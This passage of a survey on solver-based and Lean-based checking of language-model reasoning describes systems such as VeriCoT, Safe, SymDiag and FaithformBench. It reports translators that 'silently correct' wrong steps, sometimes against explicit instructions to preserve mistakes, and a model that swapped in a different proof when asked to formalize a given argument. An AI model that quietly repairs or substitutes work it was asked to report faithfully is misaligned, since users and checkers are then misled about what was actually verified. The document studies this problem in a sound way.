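VeriCoT's verdict separated right answers from wrong ones well on ProofWriter but hardly at all on BioASQ, where it validated about 86 chains and only two or three more of them had right answers than the overall accuracy would predict. The "precision" that the paper reports also concerns only the final answer, not how many of the validated steps were valid. An invalid step can pass the check if the translation turns it into a true formula (silent correction).

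Almost all of VeriCoT's coverage came from the premise search. Without that search, it validated 3.3% of chains on ProofWriter, 2.9% on BioASQ and 0.6% on SARA.

Ungrounded steps were the most common reason for rejection. In one ProofWriter chain, the model correctly worked out that a mouse visits a rabbit, but added that the mouse eating the tiger was the only case of eating. The text did not support this claim, and the argument did not need it. A BioASQ chain made a more serious mistake by stating that certain channels in cell membranes let through molecules of up to 1,000 daltons (a unit of molecular mass), then concluding that they could carry drug molecules larger than that. Z3 found the contradiction. In a SARA chain, the failed step was a remark that "there might be jurisdictional implications", which VeriCoT's logic cannot express because it states only a possibility.

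Some of these cases matter much more than others, but each makes the whole chain invalid. *Prove What You Can* (2026) describes a more lenient design, which passes each derivation to Prover9 as a separate entailment problem and leaves out those it cannot translate or prove, without counting them against the model. The share that remains determines whether the answer is fully, partially or not validated.

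### Revising and training on the verdicts

When a chain failed, Feng and colleagues showed the model the errors, formulas and premises and asked it to revise the chain. The share of valid chains rose from 45.2% to 60.1% on ProofWriter, from 25.3% to 33.4% on BioASQ and from 15.2% to 25.2% on SARA. Accuracy changed little, falling by 1.7 points on ProofWriter and rising by 0.6 points on BioASQ and 1.4 points on SARA. Revision mostly made chains easier to validate. For instance, the SARA chain passed after the model deleted the remark about jurisdiction.

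The team also used the verdicts to choose training data for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Training only on chains that VeriCoT had validated gave slightly higher accuracy than training on a random selection of Claude's chains, 79.7% against 78.5% on BioASQ and 51.1% against 47.3% on ProofWriter. A second round of training used pairs of chains, one that had passed and one that had failed, to make the model more likely to produce chains that pass. This raised the share of valid chains by about four points on each test set, while accuracy changed by less than one point. The ProofWriter scores are close to the 50% expected from guessing, since the team had removed the "unknown" items and left only two possible answers.

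### Mathematical steps in Lean

Mathematics has a large body of shared definitions, so a checker has less need to search for premises. In *Safe*, Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) turned each step of a solution into a small theorem. If a solution goes from 2x + 3 > 11 to x > 4, the theorem is that the first inequality implies the second. GPT-4o stated each theorem in Lean, and a language model trained to write Lean proofs tried up to 16 times to prove it.

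Each step is given one of four states: it needs no check, it could not be formalized, Lean accepted a proof, or every proof attempt failed. The last state is hard to interpret because the step may be wrong, the translation may be wrong, or the theorem may be true but too hard for the prover. Z3 can often settle such a case by producing a counterexample, but a failed search for a Lean proof does not produce one. Safe therefore uses a tiny neural network to estimate whether the final answer is right from the sequence of states, instead of rejecting a solution over one failure.

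Liu and colleagues used this score to pick the best of five solutions. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, the results for two models from 2024 were:

| Way of choosing | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| One solution, no choice | 49.1% | 76.9% |
| Majority vote among five | 50.5% | 78.9% |
| Lean-based score | 55.1% | 78.9% |
| Best learned step scorer | 58.1% | 79.8% |
| Lean-based score and learned scorer together | 60.0% | 80.4% |
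| Perfect choice among the five | 70.8% | 87.8% |

A learned step scorer is a language model trained to rate each step by how likely it is to lead to the right answer. It did better than the Lean-based score alone. Combining the two did best, but combining two learned scorers came close, at 59.6% and 79.8% on two models. On these models, using Lean in place of the second learned scorer solved two or three more problems out of 500. Lean helped more on one weaker model, where accuracy rose from 50.1% to 52.4%. The Lean-based score needs four to eight times as many model calls as a learned scorer. Safe also produces machine-checked proofs for individual steps, which a user can inspect.

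### Translating each step twice

VeriCoT and Safe both have trouble distinguishing a bad step from a bad translation. *SymDiag* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by having a model translate every step twice into Prolog, a logic programming language. One translation follows the text closely. For the other, the model restates the step in stricter terms to expose hidden assumptions, then translates the restatement.

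A component called the Self-Auditor compares the two programs. If they express the step's meaning differently, or if an apparent error disappears after a rewording that keeps the meaning the same, SymDiag treats the translation as the problem and tries again. Otherwise it runs the same two tests as VeriCoT, for contradiction and entailment, and returns evidence such as a counterexample or a missing premise. The model then either fixes the faulty step or rewrites the chain from that point on.

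The share of cases that got through the system without an error rose from 53.4% before auditing to 81.4% after several rounds. Translation errors fell from 20.1% to almost nothing, while failures of logic fell only slightly, from about 21% to 18%. We would expect this if the audit mostly repairs translations and leaves real reasoning errors alone, although a translator that keeps rewriting until a step passes could also hide some of those errors.

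A better test compares SymDiag's results with human judgments. On 240 reasoning chains that the team had audited by hand, covering mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge, SymDiag scored 70.7 out of 100 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. It beat a language-model judge, a learned scorer and a checker based on another theorem prover, but it still made many mistakes. Removing the step-by-step logic tests lowered the score most, and removing the Self-Auditor also lowered it substantially.

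SymDiag's feedback also raised answer accuracy over four rounds of repair, and did so faster than the other kinds of feedback. VeriCoT's accuracy stayed flat, but a difference in set-up may partly explain the contrast. In SymDiag, a model with 120 billion parameters wrote the feedback for models with between 1 billion and 20 billion, so the weaker models had more to gain. Accuracy levelled off sooner with feedback from the language-model judge, which used the same large model. This suggests that the logic tests added to the gain beyond what the large model contributed.

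### Is it better to check during the reasoning?

All of these systems wait until the chain is complete. Usmanova, Gao and colleagues (2026) argue in *SymStep* that this is too late, because an early error has by then affected everything that follows. In their system, the model makes one claim per turn in a fixed format, such as "Alice, pet, Cat". A small program keeps a grid of the values still open for each person and rejects any claim the grid rules out. When it accepts a claim, it crosses off the values the claim excludes and fills in any cell with one option left. A version called SymStep+G also gives a hint after each accepted claim, naming the open cell with the fewest options.

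This check is weaker than VeriCoT's because it tests for contradiction, not entailment. It would accept an invented claim that is consistent with the earlier ones, such as "Alex has a parking permit."

On 35 of the smaller ZebraLogic puzzles, Claude Haiku, the smallest of Anthropic's Claude models, solved 97% with SymStep+G, 80% with SymStep and none with chain of thought. The zero is doubtful, because the same model correctly answered all 15 sampled questions from the law school admission test without writing any reasoning. The team also found that their script for reading answers had missed the wordier replies of a larger Claude model, and a similar fault may have affected Haiku's chains of thought.

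The most useful evidence is an experiment that separated the hints from the rejections, on six puzzles with three runs each:

| Feedback to the model | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| None (chain of thought) | 0% |
| Rejections only | 72% |
| Hints only | 100% |
| Rejections and hints | 100% |

Haiku rarely contradicted itself, so rejecting bad claims was not what made the difference. Without hints, though, it often got stuck and went in circles. The hints may also have supplied some of the reasoning. According to the paper, a hint lists the remaining candidates, not the answer, but two hints in its sample transcript list only one candidate. One of them identifies Alice's pet as the cat before any claim in the abridged transcript has mentioned a pet.

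SymStep's results do not show that checking during the reasoning works better than checking afterwards, because none of its experiments applied the same checker to a finished chain. SymDiag's experiments suggest that step checks help, but all of its checks come afterwards, and VeriCoT and Safe did not vary the timing either. A fair comparison would keep the model, the checker and the number of model calls the same and change only the timing of the check.

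Checking steps while the model is still writing has drawbacks too. On 35 algebra problems, accuracy was 66% with SymStep's one-claim format and 89% with chain of thought, though hints brought SymStep back to 89%. On six scheduling puzzles, hints seem to have disrupted a natural order of working, and the number solved fell from five to four, too small a change to mean much. A checker that runs after the chain is complete lets the model reason in its own way and can test many steps at once, as Safe does.

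### When only part of a text fits into logic

VeriCoT cannot check a step that it cannot translate. This is a serious limitation for laws and policies, where a clear logical structure often connects terms that have no formal definition. Logitext, the system presented in *Neurosymbolic Language Reasoning as Satisfiability Modulo Theory* (Oh, Stern and colleagues, 2026), keeps such terms in ordinary language. It does not check reasoning steps, but it shows how a solver can work with text that contains them.

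One of their examples is a moderation policy. A message is disruptive if it addresses a group (C₁), if the group is defined by a trait such as nationality or race (C₂), and if the message contains bias (C₃), violence (C₄) or genocidal intent (C₅):

disruptive = C₁ ∧ C₂ ∧ (C₃ ∨ C₄ ∨ C₅)

A person marks up the clauses and writes the formula. A language model then judges each clause, and Z3 combines the judgements. "Americans love ice cream" satisfies C₁ and C₂, so the verdict depends on whether the model judges that it also satisfies any of the other three.

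The solver guarantees that the judgements are combined correctly, but not that each judgement is correct. A false "yes" on one trait does no harm if another trait in the same "or" list applies. Still, wrong judgements about single clauses were the main cause of failure. Other failures occurred because the markup treated a list of examples as a list of requirements.

In a first test with GPT-4o, Logitext did better than ordinary prompting on moderation policies and worse on legal questions. Oh and colleagues then repeated the legal tasks and a set of general ones with more examples. Logitext scored higher on seven of the ten tasks but much lower on the other three. On one legal task, accuracy was 72% with ordinary prompting and 33% with Logitext. Averaged over the ten tasks, Logitext scored about 62% and ordinary prompting about 64%.

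The solver helped far more with writing test messages for every combination of clauses a policy allows than with the simpler task of classifying a message. GPT-5, a model from 2025, missed more than 99% of the combinations that the solver Z3 could list. In classification, handing the logic to a solver helped stronger models less.

### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

Amazon Web Services (AWS), where most of VeriCoT's developers work, has sold a checking service since August 2025. It checks a chatbot's answer against a company's written rules without needing to see the model's chain of thought. AWS's *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025) uses mortgage approval as its example. The customer uploads the policy document, and language models extract variables (such as credit score and down payment) and the rules that connect them. The customer reviews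 these and tests them on sample questions. When the chatbot answers a real question, the service translates the answer into the same variables and checks it against the rules. The result is "valid" if the answer follows from the rules, "invalid" if it contradicts them, and "satisfiable" if it could be true or false depending on facts not given.

The verdict covers only what the policy's variables represent. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example of a student who claims the right to hand in homework late because of a fake doctor's note. The service may mark this claim as valid if the policy has no variable for whether a note is genuine. The service can start checking only once the answer is complete, and it only reports its findings. The customer's own software has to decide whether to block the answer, rewrite it or ask the user for more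 information.

The 99% figure comes from Amazon itself. The launch post advertises "up to 99% verification accuracy" without naming a test set or a method. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) instead claims up to 99% accuracy "at detecting correct responses". Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025), who developed the service, report in *A neurosymbolic approach to natural language formalization and verification* that it exceeds 99% soundness on their own benchmarks, with hardly any false verdicts of "valid". The service achieves this by translating each statement several times and checking that the translations are equivalent, much as SymDiag compares its two programs. Soundness in this sense is closer to precision than to accuracy, so a service can score 99% and still leave many correct answers unconfirmed, as VeriCoT did.

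The result also depends on how well the extracted rules match the document. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) announced a tool that finds the changes a policy needs to pass the customer's tests. This makes the choice of tests more important, because a rule that no test covers can still misstate the document.

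## What does a passed check show if the translation may be wrong?

A solver works on formulas, so its verdict applies to a text only if the formulas say what the text says. The argument for trusting a passed check runs:

1. If the solver reports that the formal premises entail the formal conclusion, then they do.
2. The formal premises and conclusion mean the same as those in the text.
3. Therefore, the text's conclusion follows from the text's premises.

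Only the first premise is guaranteed, and only if the solver has no bugs. In *ProofGate*, an audit of 635 Lean proofs written by two AI provers, Lean's kernel accepted every proof, though eleven also relied on a command that trusts Lean's compiler. The audit also flagged 15.2% of the formal statements in one group as not matching their source text, but this figure is rough because it comes from a model that measures how similar two texts are. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* covers five widely used collections of Lean problems and lists 398 defects that a program could confirm, including theorems with counterexamples. The kernel can't detect a mismatch between a formal statement and its source text because it never receives the source text.

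The conclusion of the argument is also limited to validity, so the text's premises may still be false, as in the example of the locked-out managers.

The second premise asks for slightly more than the argument needs. A verdict of "follows" carries over to the text as long as the text's premises entail the formal premises and the formal conclusion entails the text's conclusion:

text's premises ⊨ formal premises ⊨ formal conclusion ⊨ text's conclusion

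A translation that loses a premise can make a proof impossible, but it cannot produce a false "follows". This is why LINC's missing facts mostly led to "uncertain". A false "follows" can occur when the translation strengthens a premise, for example by reading a rule about managers as "all and only managers have access", or weakens the conclusion. The opposite changes, such as losing a premise, can produce a false "does not follow", so no bias in the translator is safe for both verdicts.

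### Three kinds of unfaithful translation

Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026), in *FaithformBench*, sort unfaithful translations of reasoning steps by what happens to the step's validity.

**Error induction** turns a valid step into a false formal statement. In one example, a, b and c are the three roots of x³ + 3x − 1, and the step correctly claims that a³ + b³ + c³ = 3. A translator called Herald kept the condition abc = 1 but dropped the condition that the numbers are roots. The formal claim therefore covers any three numbers whose product is 1. It is false for 1, −1 and −1, whose cubes add up to −1, so a checker would reject the step even though the original reasoning was sound.

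**Silent correction** turns an invalid step into a true formal statement. One altered step reads 2 × 54 = 118. The translator StepFun translated it as 2 × 54 = 108, which Lean accepts.

**Semantic drift** covers the remaining cases, in which the translation changes a statement's meaning but not whether it is true. In an extreme case, an imaginary translator would turn every valid step into 0 = 0 and every invalid one into 0 = 1. The solver's verdicts would always be right, but the formulas would not express the text's meaning.

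Silent correction often involves no real correction of the error. In each of the following examples, Lean correctly accepted the theorem it received, although the original step was wrong. One altered step was "if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51", where the correct value is 45. The translator Kimina declared x to be a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and an impossible premise implies everything, including the wrong answer. GPT-5.2 translated the false claim that a line segment is 12 units long into the theorem 12 = 12. Claude Opus 4.7 received "change = amount paid + total cost", which should have a minus sign, and added that equation as an assumption, which made it trivial to prove.

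Error induction also occurs outside mathematics. *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors* (2026) applies step checking to reasoning about computer programs. A manual review of 108 formalized steps found 90 correct. In some of the incorrect ones, the translator repeated the overall goal inside the definition of a single case, which made a sound step look invalid.

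### Why translators repair what they should report

Many systems let the translator retry until the formal text compiles, which favors translations that correct errors in the original. *LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that translates university students' proofs into Lean and returns feedback in English. Experts who reviewed the translations judged them unfaithful for 18 of 1,038 correct steps (about 2%) and 22 of 117 incorrect steps (about 19%). In 12 cases the cause was a small slip in the student's proof, such as a missing transpose that left two matrices with incompatible dimensions. Their product cannot be stated in Lean, so the translator kept revising until the slip was gone, despite instructions to preserve students' mistakes.

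Some students found their mistake by noticing that the formal version differed from what they had written. In three cases, students missed an unfaithful translation, usually because a green mark appeared next to the step, and they made no progress in their next revision.

The problem is worse when the translator writes the whole proof, because Lean checks that the formal proof establishes the theorem but not that it follows the written proof. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave GPT-6 Astra the true theorem that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1, together with a wrong proof. The proof factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and says that both factors are nonnegative, but x − 1 is negative whenever x is below 1. The correct factorization is (x − 1)²(x + 1). When asked to write "this argument" in Lean, the model used the correct factorization,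 and the proof compiled, which confirmed the theorem but not the original argument.

In their paper, Bastounis and colleagues mainly discuss OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can blow up in finite time. One lemma in the written proof bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives, but the closest Lean theorem needs five. They argue that Lean has confirmed the main theorem but left parts of the written argument unchecked. They do not say that the written lemma is wrong.

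### How FaithformBench measures the problem

Measuring silent correction requires many steps that are known to be wrong, so Cornish and colleagues made their own. They started from ProcessBench, a collection of 3,400 model-written solutions to mathematics problems, from grade school to olympiad level, that experts had checked for errors. They kept the 1,179 solutions without errors and had GPT-5.2 split them into steps and identify the earlier steps each one depends on. After they excluded declarations such as "let x = 5", which assert nothing that could be wrong, 12,784 steps remained.

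GPT-5.2 then changed each step as little as possible to make it false but plausible, such as by flipping a sign or dropping a coefficient. On average, three language models judged 97.8% of the changes effective. GPT-5.2 was one of the three, and human annotators agreed with its judgments on 95.9% of a sample of 219.

Eight translators formalized both versions of every step. Four were small models trained to translate mathematics into Lean (Goedel, Herald, Kimina and StepFun, with 7 or 8 billion parameters). The other four were much larger general-purpose models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7, Qwen Plus and GPT-5.2). For each translation that compiled, an AI prover tried to prove the statement and its negation, with two attempts at each. A proof of the negation refutes the statement. If the prover proved neither, the result was inconclusive.

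The benchmark combines three failure rates into a lower bound on unfaithfulness, U:

U = ½E + ½S + F

E is the share of valid steps whose translation the prover refuted (error induction), S is the share of altered steps whose translation it proved (silent correction), and F is the share of all translations that were unusable, for example because they did not compile. E and S are halved in U because each applies to half of the inputs. Suppose a translator is tested on 1,000 pairs of steps. If the prover refutes 50 of the valid steps and proves 300 of the altered ones, and 100 of the 2,000 translations are unusable, then U = 2.5% + 15% + 5% = 22.5%, so at least 450 translations were unfaithful. The true number may be higher, because inconclusive results are not counted as failures. A weaker prover would leave more results inconclusive, which can lower this bound but not raise it.

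Of the four specialised translators, Goedel had the lowest rate of error induction and the fewest unusable translations. It also had the highest rate of silent correction on the three harder sets of problems. On the easiest set, GSM8K, all four silently corrected a lot. Goedel still had the best overall score because it failed much less often in other ways. StepFun came second, followed by Kimina and Herald.

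Cornish and colleagues conclude that training a translator to produce provable statements also teaches it to repair errors. This is plausible, but compilation failures may explain part of the pattern. A translation that does not compile cannot be proved, so a translator that often fails to produce usable translations will score well on silent correction for that reason alone. Goedel was the only specialised translator with fewer than 10% unusable translations on the three harder sets. With only four translators, the two effects are hard to separate.

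All the general models silently corrected fewer errors than the specialised ones, and Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro beat Goedel's overall score on every set. Their general training may explain this, but so may their much larger size and their prompt, which told them not to correct errors and included worked examples of false statements translated as they stood. Whatever the reason, someone building a step checker can conclude that a large model with explicit instructions translates better than a small specialist.

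The team also repeated the test of the specialised translators with alterations made by fixed rules, such as changing the last number in a step. The ranking stayed the same, but for Goedel the share of altered steps that were proved rose by 9 to 11 percentage points on the harder sets. The rules sometimes leave a statement true, as when "17 is odd" becomes "13 is odd", which would raise the share even if the translator silently corrected nothing. But the shares for the other three translators rose by at most 5 points on the same steps, so Goedel probably corrected more of these cruder errors.

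FaithformBench cannot detect semantic drift, so the imaginary translator that writes only 0 = 0 and 0 = 1 would get a perfect score. A low value of U is therefore only weak evidence that a translator is faithful, though a high value is strong evidence that it is not. The wrong steps are also artificial, since GPT-5.2 inserted them into correct solutions. A translator may treat them differently from the mistakes a model makes when it misunderstands a problem.

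### From pass rates to a probability

How much should a passed check raise our confidence in a step? The answer depends on three numbers: the share of steps that are valid before any check (v), the share of valid steps that pass (a) and the share of invalid steps that pass (b). By Bayes' rule,

P(valid | passed) = va / (va + (1 − v)b)

As an invented example, suppose that 90% of a model's steps are valid, and that the check passes 80% of valid steps and 30% of invalid ones. Of 1,000 steps, 900 are valid and 720 of those pass, while 100 are invalid and 30 of those pass. A step that passes therefore has a 720/750 = 96% chance of being valid. If the check passes only 5% of invalid steps, that chance rises to 720/725, or about 99.3%.

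| | Passes 30% of invalid steps | Passes 5% of invalid steps |
|---|---|---|
| One passed step is valid | 0.96 | 0.993 |
| Ten passed steps are all valid | 0.66 | 0.93 |
| One passed step is valid, if only half of all steps are | 0.73 | 0.94 |
| One rejected step is valid | 0.72 | 0.65 |

The difference between 0.96 and 0.993 grows over a chain of steps. With ten steps that fail independently, the weaker check leaves a one-in-three chance that at least one is wrong. The difference also matters more on hard problems, where more of the steps are wrong. A rejection is poor grounds for discarding a step. As the last row shows, most rejected steps are valid even with the stricter check, because valid steps are so much more common than invalid ones.

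The LeanSide study provides real steps for a rough version of the same calculation. About 90% of the students' steps were correct, as in the invented example. Of the 1,038 correct steps, the tool translated 1,020 faithfully and accepted 980 of those. Of the 117 incorrect steps, it accepted one that it mistook for a restated assumption, and it may also have accepted up to 22 others that it translated unfaithfully. If it accepted all 22, an accepted step was correct with probability 980/1,003, or about 0.98. Some of the accepted steps were probably declarations, which LeanSide never rejects, so this figure may overstate the check's reliability.

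### Errors that the reasoner and the translator share

The calculation uses one value of b for all errors, but some errors are much more likely to get through than others. An arithmetic slip is visible in the text, so a careful translator will copy it into the formula, where the solver will reject it. A misreading of the problem can get through if the translator misreads it the same way. In the word problem about Martin's bells, Codex multiplied by four when it should have added four. If a model with the same tendency had written the chain of thought, and Codex had then translated the problem for the checker, the formal premises would have contained the same misreading as the steps, and every step would have passed.

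Suppose a check passes 5% of invalid steps in a test with planted errors. In actual use, 20 of every 100 invalid steps come from misreadings, and the translator makes the same misreading in 80% of those cases. Then 16 misread steps pass, plus 4 of the other 80, so the check passes 20% of invalid steps instead of 5%. If 720 valid steps also pass, a passed step is valid with probability 720/740, or about 0.973. The risk of error among passed steps has roughly quadrupled, although the solver and the benchmark score are unchanged.

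These figures are also invented, and none of the studies above measured how often a reasoner and a translator make the same mistake. The risk of a shared mistake should be greatest when one model does both jobs. Using a different model as translator ought to help, but only as far as the two models misread different things. A translator that is better at mathematics than the reasoner can also cause trouble because, like Goedel, it may correct a faulty step instead of translating it as written.

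### How well can anyone measure faithfulness?

If a translation could be tested for faithfulness directly, the second premise of the argument would need less trust. Mohammad and Sheikh (2026), in *The Faithfulness Gap*, examine how far the usual tests go. Their example is the theorem that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. (On the real line, a compact set is one that is closed and bounded.) They give three Lean translations, all of which compile:

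- The first is faithful and requires the set to be nonempty, which the English leaves unsaid.
- The second leaves that requirement out and is false, because a function on the empty set has no maximum.
- The third says that for every point y there is a point x where the function is at least as large. This is true but trivial, since x can be y itself.

A prover can reveal the problem with the second version. But it will prove both the first and the third, so a successful proof doesn't distinguish the real theorem from the empty one.

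The third version swaps "there is a point such that for every other point" with "for every point there is another". Such swaps are one of four common types of error that Mohammad and Sheikh describe. The others are dropping a premise, strengthening the conclusion, and changing the type of an object, for example from real to rational numbers. They call all four "semantic drift". FaithformBench uses the term more narrowly, excluding errors that change a true statement into a false one or the reverse. In a pilot study, 19% of one translator's statements in graduate-level analysis had drifted in the broader sense.

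Their own test generates probes, which are statements that should follow from the original theorem or should imply it. A prover then checks whether the first kind follow from the translation and whether the second kind imply it. They compared this test with simpler ones on more than 2,100 pairs of English and Lean statements, many with an error inserted by fixed rules. Each test wrongly flagged about 2% to 3% of the faithful translations.

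| Test | Unfaithful translations caught |
|---|---|
| Does it compile? | 11.4% |
| Can a prover prove it? | 41.2% |
| Translate it back into English and compare | 58.9% |
| Ask a language model | 63.3% |
| Probes | 89.6% |

(The paper's abstract attributes the 41.2% to compiling, but its results table gives that figure for provability.)

The result for probes probably overstates how well they work, because the test's probes target the same four types of error that the rules planted. Better evidence comes from 384 translations by an actual translator, and it still favours the probes. On these, the test's verdicts agreed with those of experts at a kappa of 0.77, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The language-model judge reached 0.58, and the experts agreed with one another at 0.81.

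The theory behind the test is weaker. It counts a translation as faithful if Lean's library is enough to prove it equivalent to a correct one. But any two theorems provable from the library are provably equivalent, so the trivial version of the maximum theorem would count as faithful. The test presumably works because the prover has only 30 seconds for each probe and often can't prove it in that time without using the translation.

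One of the paper's own cases shows how easy it is to misjudge a translation. The English theorem says that if a structure-preserving map between groups sends only the neutral element to the neutral element, then it never sends two different elements to the same element. The translation replaced groups with monoids, in which elements need not have inverses, and this made the theorem false. For example, adding two natural numbers sends only the pair (0, 0) to 0, but it sends both (1, 0) and (0, 1) to 1. Mohammad and Sheikh treat the change as a harmless difference of convention that no probe can detect.

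Human translations into formal statements contain many errors. In *Ground False*, An, Min and colleagues (2026) audited 367 formal statements from ProofNet, a standard set of university-level problems with Lean translations. They judged 104 of them false and another 100 unfaithful in other ways, 56% in all. Any score that uses such translations as the correct answers will reflect their errors.

*Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (Feng, Mao and colleagues, 2026) examines which parts of a translation are unfaithful, as well as whether the whole is faithful. (This is a different Feng from the one behind VeriCoT.) Its benchmark, FaithAlign, has 460 pairs of English and Lean statements, with the textbook passages that give the English its meaning. Experts drew 4,982 links between corresponding phrases and marked 750 of them as unfaithful. In one theorem, the vector space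 is over a field that an earlier passage defines as either the real or the complex numbers. ProofNet's translation covers only the complex case, which a reader can't notice from the theorem alone.

Eight models had to find the links and label them. GPT-6 Astra did best, with an F1 of 47.8% for finding defects. When scored only on whether it correctly judged a translation faithful as a whole, it reached a balanced accuracy of 93.1% (the average of its accuracy on faithful and unfaithful items). Astra usually found at least one defect in a defective translation, which is enough to reject it. But it found all of them in only 34.3% of the defective items, and in 4.5% of those with two or more, so it is much less useful for repairing translations.

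The 93.1% also depends on having the right context. The team took 85 items that have both a faithful and an unfaithful reading and removed the passages that settle which one is meant. Astra correctly answered that the question could not be decided only 28.2% of the time. With the context restored, it judged both readings correctly in 96.9% of cases, so the errors came from filling the gap with an assumption, not from misunderstanding the mathematics. Everyday text rarely includes definitions, and a judge that makes such assumptions can approve a translation of something the writer did not mean.

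Running a check again would work well if the errors were independent. A step that passed two independent checks, each with the 80% and 30% pass rates from the first example, would be valid with probability 0.985 instead of 0.96. If the second check repeated the first one's mistakes, the probability would stay at 0.96. FaithAlign's results are closer to the second case, though it tests judges of translations, not full step checkers. On average, nearly two thirds of the defects went undetected in all three of a model's attempts.

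## Can a wrong translation be detected and repaired?

A judge that misses a defect usually misses it again when it rereads the translation, so researchers have looked for other signs of an error. The easiest to obtain is the error message a solver prints when it cannot run a formula.

### What an error message can fix

Logic-LM has an optional refinement loop that uses these messages. The model receives its faulty formulas, the solver's message and some examples of common mistakes with their corrections, and writes a new version. The loop stops when the formulas run or the model has used up its attempts. In 2023, Pan and colleagues reported these results for the two test sets with the lowest executable rates:

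| Test set and model | Executable rate, before → after | Accuracy on translations that ran, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| FOLIO, GPT-4 | 79.9% → 85.8% | 80.4% → 79.9% |
| FOLIO, GPT-3.5 | 66.7% → 84.3% | 61.8% → 64.3% |
| AR-LSAT, GPT-4 | 32.6% → 39.8% | 60.0% → 58.8% |
| AR-LSAT, GPT-3.5 | 11.3% → 21.8% | 57.7% → 60.3% |

Logic-LM's refinement loop made more translations run, but those that ran were about as likely as before to give the right answer. On FOLIO's 204 questions, the loop made 12 more of GPT-4's translations run, and about 9 of these gave the right answer. But Logic-LM already fell back on a chain-of-thought answer when a translation failed. The published figures imply that these fallback answers were right about 73% of the time, which would also give about 9 out of 12. Refinement therefore seems to have given GPT-4 almost no extra correct answers. By the same estimate, it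 gave GPT-3.5 about five.

The reason is that error messages only concern grammar. *Instruct, Not Answer* (2026) lists typical translation errors, including an unclosed parenthesis, the use of "like" and "likes" as separate predicates, and an invented premise. The unclosed parenthesis stops the solver and produces an error message. The other two produce well-formed formulas, so the solver runs them and reports no error. Similarly, GPT-4's constraint Dan > Eve was as grammatical as the correct Dan < Eve, so the loop never sent it back.

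Repairing a formula can remove part of its meaning. One of GPT-4's malformed formulas was Rating(subway, y) ∧ y > 9. Rewriting it as Rating(subway, good) would eliminate the error message but also drop the requirement that the rating be above nine.

### When the formulas contradict each other

Some errors of meaning show up in the solver's output, because a puzzle that has a solution should not translate into constraints that have none. *From Errors to Proofs* (2026) describes a system that responds to such a failure by extracting a minimal unsatisfiable core, which is a set of constraints that conflict with one another but would stop conflicting if any one were removed. The model then compares the core with the problem text and revises its translation.

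In SatLM's problem about the 30-inch dog, the core would contain only the equations for the lengths of the dog, its tail and its head, and the equation that adds head and tail to get the whole. The model can check this short list and find that the last equation leaves out the dog's body. If the solver reported only "no solution", the model would have to search the whole translation.

Contradictory premises are more dangerous in a theorem prover, because they entail every conclusion, so the prover returns a proof instead of an error. In *Prove What You Can*, a repair stage changed 378 verdicts and got 52 of them wrong. In 41 of those 52, the formal premises contradicted each other, and the verdict became "true" because the system tried to prove the conclusion before its negation. Another 28 changes were also based on contradictory premises, and were right only because the correct answer happened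 to be "true".

In 17 of these 69 cases, the translator treated "either … or" as allowing both, although the puzzle's generator used the phrase to mean only one. This can produce a contradiction. Suppose that anyone who is either a manager or an engineer carries exactly one badge, and that Alex, who is both, carries two. The rule does not apply to Alex if "either … or" means only one, but if it allows both, Alex must carry exactly one badge and also two. One extra call to Z3 to check whether the premises can all be true together would have flagged all 69 cases.

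### Repairing one translation or choosing among several

If repair mostly fixes grammar, a system may do better to write several translations and choose one. *Beyond Self-Refinement*, a 2026 workshop paper, compares the two strategies on FOLIO with GPT-4 and Prover9. Refinement did not improve accuracy, which levelled off at 77.94%, while two selection methods reached 79.90%. One method chose between the original and refined translations, and the other combined several translations, taking their uncertainty into account.

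That is a difference of four questions on a test of 204. FOLIO has known errors, so it is hard to conclude much from so small a gap. The survey *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (Brunello, Curaba and colleagues, 2026) warns that annotation errors can substantially distort reported scores. The same team has published corrected formulas in *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026).

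The workshop paper's highest figure, 84.31%, comes from a system that wrote several chains of thought and turned each into a logic program. It is not comparable with the other two figures because it is a pass@3 score. Pass@k is usually defined as the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is right. On that definition, 84.31% is the most that any method of choosing among the same three programs could score. A real method would probably score lower, because it would have to choose without the answer key.

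The ceiling is also less impressive than it looks, because each FOLIO question has only three possible answers. Three independent random guesses would include the right one about 70% of the time (1 − (2/3)³).

### Translating there and back

Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, look for disagreement in a different place. Their system handles each sentence as follows:

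1. A language model translates the English into a formula.
2. It translates the formula back into English, without access to the original.
3. It translates the new English into a second formula.
4. Z3 searches for a situation in which one formula is true and the other false. If there is none, the formulas are equivalent and the sentence passes.
5. If they differ, a language model compares the texts in order and names the first stage that changed the meaning. The system redoes that stage, using the model's explanation, and then every later stage. It tests again, and repeats this up to three times.

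Take an invented traffic rule: "A driver must stop for a stopped school bus, unless the road is divided." The first formula might be:

```
bus_stopped ∧ ¬divided → driver_stops
```

Suppose the model translates this back as "When a school bus has stopped, a driver must stop on an undivided road and must drive on if the road is divided." The second formula is then:

```
bus_stopped → (driver_stops ↔ ¬divided)
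```

Z3 finds that the first formula allows a driver to stop for the bus on a divided road, while the second forbids it. A good diagnosis would place the fault in stage 2, and the system would then rewrite the English and try again.

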